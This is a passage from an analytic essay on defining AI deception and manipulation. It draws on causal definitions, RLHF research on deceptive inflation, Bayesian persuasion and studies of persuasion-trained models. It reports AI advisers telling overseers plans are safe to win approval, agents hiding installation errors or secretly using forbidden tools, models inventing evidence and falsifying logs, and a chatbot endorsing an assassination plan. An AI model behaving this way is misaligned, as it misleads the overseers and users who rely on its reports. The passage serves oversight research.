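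The intention condition excludes a different kind of accident. A submarine honestly signals the location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and the receiver comes to believe the mines are somewhere else. The submarine does not share this false belief, so the rule that excludes the umpire's case does not apply here. But the submarine did not signal in order to send the receiver to the wrong place, so it has not deceived anyone.

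An adviser can exploit the exemption for sincere statements by changing its own beliefs. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) warns that a system might satisfy some definition of honesty and still deceive people in this way. For instance, training on approval might teach an adviser to interpret test results too favourably and then report its conclusion faithfully. Unlike the umpire's errors, the adviser's would all favour approval, but its reports would not count as deception under the definition.

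The definition is harsher on an adviser that never looks at the plan. If the adviser says "safe" every time to get approval, its report does not depend on whether the plan is safe, so it does not believe what it says. When the plan is unsafe, it deceives the overseer just as much as an adviser that saw the danger. This seems right to me, since telling someone that a plan is safe without checking misleads them.

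Under this definition, a belief that changes no decision in the graph doesn't count as a belief. Suppose the overseer must approve any plan that has passed a checklist. The adviser says that an unsafe plan is safe, and the overseer is persuaded. They would have approved it anyway, so by this definition they don't believe it is safe and the adviser hasn't deceived them. Most people would still say that the adviser lied to them. If the graph also includes a decision about how closely to monitor the plan, the definition counts this as deception, provided that the overseer would monitor an unsafe plan more closely and the adviser intends to prevent this. But a behavioural definition can't detect a belief that affects no decision at all.

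The last case is a false belief that the adviser does not correct. The formal conditions require the receiver to have a false belief, but they do not require the sender to have caused it. An adviser rewarded for approval may stay silent about an unsafe plan that the overseer assumes is safe. When this silence is compared with honest reporting, the adviser intends the resulting approval. The adviser also does not believe the plan is safe, because its silence does not respond to the plan's safety. It has therefore deceived the overseer without sending any message.

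### The two advisers

The approval-rewarded adviser that always says "safe" deceives the overseer whenever the plan is unsafe, provided the reference policy is honest reporting. It intends to get approval, the overseer falsely believes the plan is safe, and the adviser would have said "safe" whatever it had seen. If the reference policy is silence instead, the adviser intends nothing, so the same false statement is not deception.

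In the 80% of cases where the plan is safe, the overseer's belief is true, so neither adviser has deceived them under this definition. The truth-rewarded adviser never deceives, because it never leaves the overseer with a false belief.

The definition is more useful to an overseer when applied to policies instead of single reports. Sahbane and colleagues' filter, which checks every setting, would reject the approval-rewarded adviser's policy even on a day when the plan was safe. But this requires knowing what the adviser would have said about an unsafe plan, which the overseer can't learn from a transcript about a safe one.

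### Deception without intention

The 2022 paper defined an incentive to deceive without using intention, belief or a chosen reference policy. The definition starts from an equilibrium and builds the incentive in steps.

The sender has an incentive to *influence* the receiver's decision if some policy that is worse for the sender would have led to a different decision, whichever best response the receiver chose. It is an incentive to *signal* a fact if it would disappear once the receiver could observe the fact directly. It is an incentive to *deceive* if, in addition, the receiver decides differently from how they would have after observing the fact.

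The approval-rewarded adviser does worse by reporting honestly than by always saying "safe", and honest reports would lead the overseer to reject unsafe plans. If the overseer could see the plan's safety, they would ignore the adviser and reject the unsafe plans they now approve. The adviser therefore has an incentive to deceive. The truth-rewarded adviser has an incentive to signal, since false reports would change the overseer's decisions, but it has no incentive to deceive, because the overseer already decides exactly as they would if they could see the plan's safety. This comparison distinguishes the two advisers without requiring a choice between honesty and silence as the reference.

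Ward and colleagues call a sender's policy *truthful* about a fact if the receiver always acts as if they had observed that fact. They prove that, in a two-player game, a sender with an incentive to signal a fact has an incentive to deceive about it if and only if its policy is not truthful. They also prove that if the sender affects the receiver's payoff only through the receiver's own decision, the receiver does best when the sender is truthful.

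This standard is very demanding. The tennis umpire does not meet it, because the player will occasionally act differently from someone who had seen the ball clearly. Any adviser that signals with imperfect information also fails to meet it.

The 2022 definition also covers side effects. In an example adapted from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, an AI is rewarded for accurately predicting whether a diamond is still in a vault. Its most accurate prediction is a set of coordinates so precise that no human can interpret them, so its human operator learns nothing and has to guess. Under the 2022 definition, the AI has an incentive to deceive the operator. Under the 2023 definition, it does not deceive the operator, because it gains nothing from their ignorance.

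In another example, an AI in a nuclear command system earns reward for preventing launches, and can deliver or block an intelligence report it has not read. If an incoming attack is more likely than not, the human commander would launch without the report, so the AI delivers it. If an attack is less likely than not, the commander would hold back without the report, so the AI blocks it. The 2022 definition counts the blocking as deception, although the AI doesn't know what it is hiding. Ward and colleagues expected a definition based on honesty to exclude such cases. The 2023 definition may still include them, because it requires only that the sender does not believe the false proposition, and an AI that would block the report regardless of its contents has no belief about them.

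According to Ward and colleagues, this generality gives strong assurance but lumps together very different behaviour. The vault example matters most for overseeing an AI that reasons better than its overseer, because an overseer who cannot follow a correct argument still has to guess. The 2022 definition is more useful to an overseer who wants to know whether they are well informed. Intention becomes useful when they already know they are badly informed and want to know why.

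### Measuring how wrong the overseer is

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, measure how far a human misjudges what a system has done, rather than treating belief as all-or-nothing. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In their model, the human sees only part of what happened, such as a log file, and assigns a probability to each history that could have produced what they saw.

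Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a history $s$ to the human, and let $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ be the value the human expects after seeing only the observable part of it. The *overestimation error* and *underestimation error* are

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)).$$

$\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ are the averages of $E^+$ and $E^-$ over the histories that a policy $\pi$ produces. $J(\pi)$ is the average true value over these histories, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ is the average apparent value. If each history always produces the same observations, RLHF with unlimited data selects the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$.

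A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent value than a reference policy. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error and a lower true value than the reference policy. The human is then better informed about the system's performance, but the system performs worse. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next step.

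One of their examples shows both faults. An agent has installed the programming language Python for a user and can now install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The installation succeeds half the time, and success adds 5 to the user's utility while failure subtracts 1. The agent can skip the installation, install quietly (which logs only errors) or install verbosely, which fills the log with detail and subtracts 1 from the user's utility if the installation succeeds. If the log doesn't mention NumPy, the agent either skipped the installation or completed it quietly. A trusting human gives quiet success a probability of 0.9, and a sceptical one gives it 0.1.

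| Option | True value | Apparent value to the trusting human | Apparent value to the sceptical human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install verbosely | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Installing quietly is really the best option. With the trusting human, training selects skipping, because a log without errors looks like a success. The human overestimates the result by 4.5, which is deceptive inflation. (It also meets the definition of overjustification, since a small underestimation error disappears and the true value falls.)

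With the sceptical human, training selects the verbose installation. The human would have undervalued the quiet one by 2.25 on average, but judges the verbose one correctly. The user is still 0.5 worse off, because the agent gave up performance to look convincing.

No intermediate level of trust solves the problem. A quiet installation can at best produce a log with no errors, and skipping the installation produces that log every time. Skipping therefore always looks better than installing quietly, and training never selects the best option.

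Lang and colleagues prove that this pattern is general when each history always produces the same observations. Under this condition, if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with any truly optimal policy that RLHF would not have selected.

The proof is short. For any policy, overestimation minus underestimation equals apparent value minus true value:

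$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

The selected policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the optimal one, so the right-hand side is larger for the selected policy. The left-hand side must then be larger too, so overestimation has increased (deceptive inflation), underestimation has decreased (overjustification), or both.

Overjustification is hard to classify as either conviction or steering. The sceptical human reads a detailed log, weighs good evidence and reaches a true conclusion, which looks like conviction. But the agent produced that evidence because it raises the rating, even though the human would not have considered the evidence worth producing. Under the game-based definition this is not deception, because nobody believes anything false.

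I think overjustification is sometimes worthwhile. The human in this model only rates what happened, so accurate beliefs only help them give accurate ratings. A real overseer has to decide what to do next, and might gladly accept a long log to be sure that the software works. In Lang and colleagues' terms, the true value should already include this benefit, but it is easy to leave out.

### Suspicion does not solve it

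A second example from the same paper is closer to ordinary concealment. The agent has installed a graphics driver and can now install CUDA, which lets programs run on graphics cards. Success is worth 10 and failure is worth −5. The agent can suppress error messages so that a failure doesn't appear in the log, and the user rates a hidden failure 1 point lower than a visible one.

If the installation succeeds half the time, training favours hiding errors unless a human who sees a log with no mention of CUDA believes there is more than a five-sixths chance that the agent has hidden a failure. Few people are that suspicious of a log with no errors.

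More suspicion can make things worse. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should not attempt it, and the human thinks it 90% likely that a log without CUDA hides a failure. The human then values not trying at $-0.9 \times 6 = -5.4$, although its true value is 0. The human values an open attempt at $0.1 \times 10 - 0.9 \times 5 = -3.5$, which is its true value. Training therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the human rates an open attempt higher than not trying.

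Sometimes no improvement to the human's ratings is enough to help. Lang and colleagues describe a choice in which no consistent way of rating what the human sees leads training to the best option. The best option and a worse one usually look identical, but the best one occasionally produces a visibly different result. If the human rates that result below the usual one, training selects the worse option, which never produces it. If the human rates it higher, training selects for producing that result directly.

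The same arithmetic applies to the adviser if we count its report as part of what the overseer observes. (Lang and colleagues set aside systems that tell people directly how their actions turned out.) Let a safe plan that goes ahead be worth 1, a rejected plan 0 and an unsafe plan that goes ahead −1, so that both mistakes are equally bad. Suppose the overseer believes every report. Honest reporting then has an apparent and a true value of 0.8. Always saying "safe" is deceptive inflation, with an apparent value of 1, a true value of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ and an average overestimation of 0.4.

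If the adviser stays silent, the overseer still approves the plan, but with only the original 80% confidence, so the approved plan looks worth 0.6. Honest reporting appears to be worth more than that, so a silent adviser does not show deceptive inflation. The game-based definition counted the same silence as deception because it depends on the overseer's decision, not on how pleased they are with it.

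Now suppose the overseer knows the adviser always says "safe". They value each approved plan at 0.6, which is the correct average. They undervalue the safe plans and overvalue the unsafe ones, and the errors cancel. Lang and colleagues prove that the errors cancel whenever the human knows the policy and reasons perfectly about it. Such an overseer can't tell which plans are unsafe, but if they could choose between the two advisers, they would correctly value the honest one at 0.8 and prefer it. In practice, people judge a system's behaviour without knowing its policy, and the policy is often what they are trying to find out.

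### What later work has added

If the trainer knew how people interpret what they see, it could correct for their errors. Lang and colleagues tested this on simulated humans in four versions of the installation examples. Ordinary RLHF produced the wrong action in all four, and the corrected method produced the right one in three. In the fourth, different values for hidden and open success would have produced the same feedback, so the trainer could not tell what the human wanted even with perfect knowledge of the human's beliefs. One of the three successes had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

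People do not hold probabilities over whole histories of a computer system, so Lang and colleagues suggested modelling their beliefs about the few features that matter to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) takes up this idea. Its guarantee holds only if the assumed model of human belief is broad enough to include the real one. Ordinary RLHF does not meet this condition, because it in effect assumes that people see everything.

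*RLHS* (2025) extends the problem to people who misjudge the future. In Lang and colleagues' model, the human sees only part of what has already happened, and nothing after the interaction affects the result. *RLHS* considers what the user does next because of the system's advice, and how well it turns out for them. This fits the overseer's situation better, because the harm from approving an unsafe plan comes later.

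Researchers have also tested the theory's main prediction with language models. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) trained agents on role-play, online shopping and search-based question answering, with raters who saw only part of the record. Some agents deceived the raters even before this training, and rewarding them for success raised the deception rate to nearly 100%. In the search task, some agents used forbidden tools without disclosing it. The paper's own training method reduced deception to nearly zero in all three tasks. In the search and shopping tasks, it also led to more success within the rules than any alternative.

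Deceptive inflation does not show whether a model misleads people because doing so earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) comes closer to testing this by changing what a model believes about its grader. Some copies of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership demands honesty, and others learned the reverse. An early version of the model broke an explicit promise in 40% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and in 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The gap was much larger for a version from later in training, which broke the promise in 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The pattern was the same in a second task, where the model could falsify a log. The later version's honesty seems to depend on what it expects to earn reward, which is close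 to what the causal definition of intention requires.

The survey *AI Deception* describes another approach, *deceptive reinforcement learning*, in which the training objective rewards the agent both for doing its task and for manipulating an observer's beliefs. This models the observer's beliefs explicitly, but it assumes the deceptive objective that an overseer would be trying to detect.

Under any of these definitions, an overseer still has to recognise deception by a system that reasons better than they do. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that model each other's reasoning to different depths. A shallower reasoner can't in general work out the intentions of a deeper one, but it can notice that the other's behaviour doesn't fit any pattern it expects. It can then stop trusting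 its own model and act defensively, for example by refusing offers. In two simple games, this led to fairer results and less exploitation. Alon and colleagues warn that such a detector can become too sensitive and flag deception where there is none.

An overseer could use this idea against the approval-rewarded adviser. If 20% of plans are unsafe, a truthful adviser has only about a 1% chance ($0.8^{20}$) of giving no warnings in 20 reports. An overseer who knew this rate could therefore become suspicious of an adviser that never warns, without learning which plans are unsafe. The adviser could avoid suspicion by warning about a random fifth of plans, but it would lose those approvals and earn 0.8 on average, no more than it would by reporting honestly.

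## When nothing false is said: selected evidence, concealment and bypassed reasoning

Someone can manipulate a listener by telling the truth. Carroll and colleagues give the example of telling a person about recent plane crashes to keep them from boarding a plane. The listener comes to believe, falsely, that the flight is dangerous, so a definition of deception might still apply. Economists have a harder case, in which the speaker discloses everything, the listener reasons perfectly, and the speaker still benefits.

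### A prosecutor who discloses everything

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who gets a utility of 1 from any conviction and a judge who gets a utility of 1 from any correct verdict. Each gets 0 otherwise. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must by law report the full outcome honestly. The judge knows the design and knows that the prosecutor chose it to get convictions.

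With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is more likely to be innocent than guilty. The prosecutor does best with a test that always flags guilty defendants and flags innocent ones with probability 3/7. It flags $0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6$ of all defendants, and the probability that a flagged defendant is guilty is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = 0.5.$$

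When the probability of guilt is exactly 0.5, the two verdicts are equally good for the judge, and the model assumes that she chooses the one the prosecutor prefers. If the test flagged slightly fewer innocent people, convicting would be the better choice for her. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains the design with two bins. A perfect test puts the guilty in a "convict" bin and the innocent in an "acquit" bin. The prosecutor then moves innocent people into the "convict" bin until the share of guilty people there is just high enough for the judge to keep convicting everyone in it.

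Bayes' rule doesn't prevent this, because it restricts only the average of the judge's beliefs. Her belief in guilt ends up at 0.5 for 60% of defendants and at 0 for the other 40%, which averages to the original 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, so every spread of beliefs with the right average has some test that produces it. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 when the judge's belief in guilt is below 0.5 and 1 when it is 0.5 or more. If a test always leaves her belief at either 0 or 0.5, the prosecutor's average payoff rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as her average belief rises from 0 to 0.5. At an average belief of 0.3, the payoff is 0.6.

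| Investigation | Defendants convicted | Innocent defendants convicted (share of all) | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60% | 30% | 70% |
| Complete | 30% | 0% | 100% |

The prosecutor's investigation does not make the judge's verdicts any more accurate. She is right 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence.

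This prosecutor has an incentive to control the judge's belief, and the causal definition of intention also applies. A complete investigation would earn the prosecutor 0.3, but it would earn 0.6 if the judge were going to convict the flagged innocent defendants anyway, so the prosecutor intends those convictions. Even the behavioural definition of deception applies to those defendants' cases, because the judge acts as she would if she had seen that the defendant was guilty. But, as in the war game, the definition counts a correct probability as a false belief. The example does not meet any definition that requires a false statement, an inaccurate estimate, a secret or a mistake in reasoning.

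Tadepalli's forum post, also titled *Bayesian Persuasion*, suggests the model to people worried about persuasive AI. An adviser rewarded for approval gains nothing from persuasion when 80% of plans are safe, because the overseer already approves by default. If only 40% are safe, and the adviser may choose the safety test but must report the result honestly, it will choose a test that passes every safe plan and two thirds of the unsafe ones. This test passes 80% of plans, half of which are safe, and the overseer approves every plan that passes. The overseer is right 60% of the time, the same as if they had rejected every plan.

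An overseer who could make binding promises would do better. If they promised to approve a plan only when the test left no doubt, the adviser would choose a complete test, since that would get the safe plans approved. But to keep the promise, the overseer would have to reject plans backed by weaker evidence, even if they were probably safe. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge can't commit to this, because in their model she always chooses the best verdict given the evidence she has.

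### From selecting evidence to inventing it

The model also assumes that the sender can't distort or conceal a result once it is known. Kamenica (2019) describes an alternative with the same outcomes, in which the sender chooses how much to find out, the receiver sees that choice, and the sender then decides what to reveal through messages the receiver can verify.

An adviser that runs its tests in private can do more damage. Suppose again that 40% of plans are safe, that safe plans always pass a certain test, and that unsafe plans pass it a third of the time. The adviser reports that a plan has passed. An overseer who assumes that the adviser ran one test puts the probability that the plan is safe at $0.4/(0.4+0.2)$, or about 0.67. But the adviser runs the test up to three times and reports only a passing result. An unsafe plan then has a 70% chance of passing at least once, so the true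 probability of safety is about 0.49. The overseer should reject the plan but approves it because of a report that contains nothing false.

Models trained to persuade may go beyond selecting true evidence. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models to act as prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913. The prosecutor was supposed to use only a fixed list of evidence for each case. Another language model played the juror and stated a probability of conviction after each of three turns. The reward was the change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

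When the juror's belief started at 10%, training raised the average change in that belief from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller of the two main models. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also misrepresented real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror, for example by urging it to update its belief. They invented more claims in two settings they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

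Wei and colleagues then tested which of 42 persuasive strategies were associated with larger changes in belief, controlling for the strength of each case and for differences between models and prompts. Misrepresentation, pressure and false information were among the strongest, as were some legitimate strategies, including appeals to logic. Training rewarded conviction and steering equally, so it could favour whichever was easier to learn.

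Some of the invented claims may have been honest mistakes. When the researchers asked the models whether these claims were true, versions from later in training were worse at recognising the inventions, and models did worse during a trial than outside it. Training models to spot inventions did not reliably make them more honest. Combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a few clean demonstrations and a penalty for bad strategies worked best. However, Wei and colleagues did not list leaving out evidence separately among the 11 strategies they classed as bad, so a model that learned to select true evidence as cleverly as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor might avoid the penalty.

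### Covertness

The adviser that repeats its tests in private differs from the prosecutor in what the other party knows. Carroll and colleagues call this *covertness*, the degree to which a person is unaware of the specific ways a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It is one of their four axes for comparing notions of manipulation, along with incentives, intent and harm.

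A March 2023 preprint combined three of the four axes into a definition: a system manipulates people when it behaves "as if it were pursuing an incentive" to influence them, and does so intentionally and covertly. The published version kept the four axes but dropped the definition. The words "as if" let the definition cover a system that does no planning, such as a lookup table filled with an ideal planner's answers. They also make the definition loose, because almost any behaviour fits some objective.

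Carroll and colleagues include covertness because people can't consent to influence they don't know about, and may fail to resist it. They argue that people are manipulated only if they don't know about the influence. If they do know, it is persuasion when they accept it and coercion when they don't.

The condition separates the two advisers better than the definitions of incentive, intention or deception did. Suppose the overseer wrongly thinks that the approval-rewarded adviser is the truth-rewarded one. The overseer then believes that the report "safe" depends on the plan, when the adviser would have sent it whatever the plan was. Because the overseer is unaware of this, the report is covert even if the plan happens to be safe, a case that the definition of deception did not count as deceptive. If the overseer learns how the adviser is rewarded, the same report is no longer covert.

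Carroll and colleagues admit that it is unclear what a person must be unaware of for a system's influence to count as covert. It could be how the system makes decisions, how developers trained it, or even that a system is operating at all. An overseer whose adviser reasons better than they do will seldom understand exactly why it chose its words, even when it is honest, so a strict reading would make every such adviser covert. On a looser reading, it might be enough to tell the overseer once that the adviser earns reward for approval, which would do little to help them judge its next argument.

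Covertness is also hard to measure. People may be wrong about what a system is doing to them, and asking whether it influenced them may prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues suggest instead measuring how well people understand the system, for instance by testing whether they can predict its behaviour. But the designers of a complex system may not understand it well either.

The philosophical objection is that much manipulation happens in the open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) lists peer pressure, nagging and guilt trips, all of which are hard to miss. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be secret. This works for Iago, who pretends to be Othello's friend, but a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone has no secret intention. Carroll and colleagues would presumably say that a parent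 who gives in unwillingly has been coerced. That word seems too strong, because a nagged parent can still refuse.

### Concealment within a conversation

*Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues* (Brännström, Sakama and Nieves, 2025) expresses a similar set of conditions in logic. It represents a conversation as a set of arguments that support or attack one another, together with each speaker's beliefs about them. A speaker who makes an argument is truthful if they believe it, lies if they disbelieve it and bluffs if they do neither. Manipulation succeeds, even without a lie, if the listener's belief changes, the speaker intended the change and the speaker concealed something.

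Their example is a real exchange between a chatbot and a man who later went to prison for trying to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. He told the chatbot that he thought his purpose was to assassinate her. It called the idea very wise, and when he asked why, it said that he was very well trained. In the model, his belief starts at a strength of 0.2, below the belief threshold of 0.3. It rises to 0.8 after the chatbot's approval, falls to 0.4 when he asks why, and returns to 0.8 after the answer. The model classifies the chatbot's approval as a lie and its answer as a bluff.

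These labels depend on beliefs that nobody observed. Brännström and colleagues stipulate that the chatbot did not believe the plan was wise. They also stipulate that the man did not yet believe in his purpose when he announced it, so his opening statement also counts as a lie in their model.

An overseer would have more trouble with the other two conditions. In this model, a speaker intends a belief if they believe that the listener will come to hold it, so an honest adviser that expects to be believed meets this condition. A speaker conceals an argument's bearing on a conclusion if the listener accepts a chain of steps from one to the other but does not believe that the two are directly linked. This describes the chatbot's talk of training, but also most long proofs. A mathematician who leads a student from a lemma to a surprising theorem, one valid step at a time, would meet all three conditions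 for manipulation.

Brännström and colleagues also describe a strategy closer to ordinary concealment, in which the speaker withholds an argument the listener would recognise as relevant. The adviser that explains a plan's three simple benefits but omits its subtle flaw fits this description. To check for this, an auditor would have to know about the flaw and that the overseer would have thought it mattered.

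### Bypassed reasoning

Other definitions are based on what the influence does to a person's thinking. In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Kenton and colleagues ask whether a system has bypassed a human's rational deliberation. According to Carroll and colleagues, this definition also requires that the human's response benefit the system, but does not mention intent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why bypassing is hard to define. Taken literally, it covers subliminal advertising as people commonly imagine it, where a hidden message makes someone buy a drink without thinking. Few real cases are like this. Someone being guilt-tripped, for example, does deliberate, and gives the guilt a good deal of weight. But if bypassing includes any non-rational influence, the definition covers too much. A graphic picture of what smoking does to the lungs may tell a smoker nothing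 new, but it doesn't seem manipulative. Neither does dressing well for a job interview, although one good suit is poor evidence of what someone is usually like.

One could widen the idea of reason to include fitting emotions. Fear of lung cancer would then be a rational response to the picture. But someone would still have to decide which emotions are fitting, which is nearly the same problem as deciding which appeals are manipulative.

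Wording raises the problem even when every statement is accurate. Patients seem more willing to have an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% death rate. A surgeon has to mention one of these figures first, so some philosophers argue that choosing the order deliberately is not manipulative. The encyclopedia's counterargument is that passengers on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, an AI adviser has to put either a plan's benefits or its risks first, but that doesn't mean it may choose whichever order gets the plan approved.

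More recent accounts drop the idea that manipulation bypasses reasoning. For Massimo Renzo, a manipulator uses someone's ability to reason to stop them from responding properly to their reasons. For Michael Klenk, a manipulator is careless about whether their method reveals reasons to the other person. Klenk's account is easier to apply to a machine because this carelessness can be identified by what causes the machine's message. If an adviser would have sent the same message whatever the reasons were, its message reveals none. The approval-rewarded adviser meets this condition whether or not the plan is safe, and the truth-rewarded adviser does not in either case.

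The prosecutor's test is an intermediate case. It responds to guilt, since it clears four in seven innocent people, but only as much as the prosecutor needs to keep the judge convicting. A definition based on whether influence tracks reasons must therefore specify how closely it has to track them and which reasons count. The encyclopedia lists several candidates for which reasons count, including those that exist and those the person is in a position to see. These two kinds differ for an overseer who can't follow a correct argument.

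Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will work. Felicia Ackerman argues that features such as deceptiveness, pressure and impaired deliberation are connected with manipulation, but that none is necessary or sufficient. If so, no fixed definition will match the ordinary meaning of the word, though one could still be useful for a narrower purpose, such as deciding which training methods to avoid.

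### Harm

The definition in Carroll and colleagues' preprint does not require harm, which they treat as a separate axis. If manipulation had to be harmful, nobody could manipulate a person for their own good. Yet people argue about whether governments should steer citizens towards healthier choices, even after someone shows that the choices are healthier. The encyclopedia also has an example of a friend who manipulates a woman out of returning to an abusive partner. Manipulating her may be the right thing to do, but it would have been better to find another way.

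A system's designers could still focus only on harmful manipulation, but they would need to say which changes in a person's beliefs are harmful. Carroll and colleagues expect this to be politically fraught in realistic settings. One approach compares how the person changed with how they would have changed without the system. This choice of comparison can hide a value judgement, since some users would have become more polarised on their own.

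The prosecutor's investigation shows how quickly such judgements arise, even when everyone agrees on the facts. The judge's verdicts are as accurate as they would be without an investigation, but she now convicts innocent people instead of freeing an equal number of guilty ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge cares equally about both mistakes, so by her own standards she has lost nothing. Anyone who thinks it worse to convict an innocent person will say that the investigation did serious harm. An overseer must similarly weigh approving unsafe plans against rejecting safe ones.

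### The European Union's wording

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, in *Chapter II*, combines several of these conditions. Point (a) bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or ones that are "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, if either the "objective" or the "effect" is a material distortion of people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and significant harm must result or be reasonably likely. An amending regulation added two more prohibitions to the article from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

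In the EU AI Act's ban, the word "objective" resembles a definition of manipulation by intention, and "effect" resembles a definition by effect. The first proposal covered only systems intended to modify behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, later changes extended the ban to systems that change behaviour merely as an effect. The ban can therefore apply to a system with no incentive to influence anyone, such as a chatbot that has picked up manipulative habits from novels.

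But the technique must also be "purposefully" manipulative, even if the distortion that follows is only an effect, because the conditions are cumulative, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*. The law firm Freshfields reports that the European Commission's guidelines apply "purposefully" to techniques designed to influence or control behaviour or that "objectively aim" to do so, while incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban. It seems an observer could establish an objective aim from the system's behaviour, as in the causal test for intention. If regulators read the phrase that way, the ban could cover a chatbot that learned from user ratings to lie about bookings, even though no designer wanted it to.

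Financial law has the same division. Carroll and colleagues note that the legal definition of market manipulation requires intent in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

An adviser that chose a weak safety test and disclosed everything about it would probably fall outside the European ban. The overseer would know more than with no test but less than with a complete one, so whether the adviser impaired their ability to make an informed decision depends on which of the two is the baseline.

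### Manipulative cues and changed minds

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper, describes a manipulative process in which a system deliberately gets around or weakens a person's capacity to reason. The paper treats this process as harmful in itself, whether or not it succeeds, and measures the outcome separately. It does not adopt the European definition, partly because an ethical experiment can't inflict significant harm.

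The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the topic. A third of them read cards with short arguments. The rest talked for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative techniques in half of these conversations, and not to invent information or deceive anyone in the other half.

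Another language model measured the process by searching the public policy conversations for eight cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. In separate conversations with simulated people, the figures were 64.5% and 22.3%, compared with 1.9% when the model's task was just to help the person decide. Giving the model a side to argue for was apparently enough to produce some manipulation, even without instructions to manipulate.

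The researchers measured the outcome by counting how many of the people who started on the other side changed sides. The percentages below come from these counts.

| Topic | Read cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the model used cues at more than three times the rate when instructed to manipulate, but the instructions made no significant difference to how many people changed their minds. They made no significant difference to that number on investments either, where the researchers did not count cues because they had validated their judge only on public policy. Health was the exception, since only the model instructed to manipulate did better than the cards. Results also varied by country, and participants in India usually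 differed from those in the other two countries.

The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows how much a conversation adds to selected evidence, not how manipulation compares with neutral information. The model also gave ordinary arguments, so a changed mind doesn't show that manipulation worked, which is why the researchers call this measure *persuasive* efficacy.

People were more likely to change their minds in conversations where the model disparaged some group or cast doubt on sources such as the media, and less likely where it appealed to fear or guilt. Those appeals may put people off, or the model may have used them when someone was already resisting.

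The count of cues is uncertain. The judging model agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of a harder set. On a small sample of hard cases, the experts' labels agreed only slightly with the model's, and no better than chance with lay people's. If people can't agree on whether a sentence is an appeal to guilt or a fair reminder of consequences, a definition that depends on such cues will be hard to apply to borderline cases.

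The study's questionnaire gives some indication of covertness, although the study was not designed to measure it. In the public policy experiments, the chatbot argued for one side throughout. Participants rated the statement that it had given them a balanced and objective perspective on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.7 when the model had only a goal and 3.5 when it had instructions to manipulate.

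## Influence measured against what the person would otherwise have believed

Under some definitions, a system has influenced someone if their beliefs, preferences or choices differ from a *baseline*, meaning those they would otherwise have had. The system's reasons don't matter, so these definitions cover a recommender that changes its users' tastes without having any incentive to, and an adviser that leaves out a plan's subtle flaw without intending to get the plan approved.

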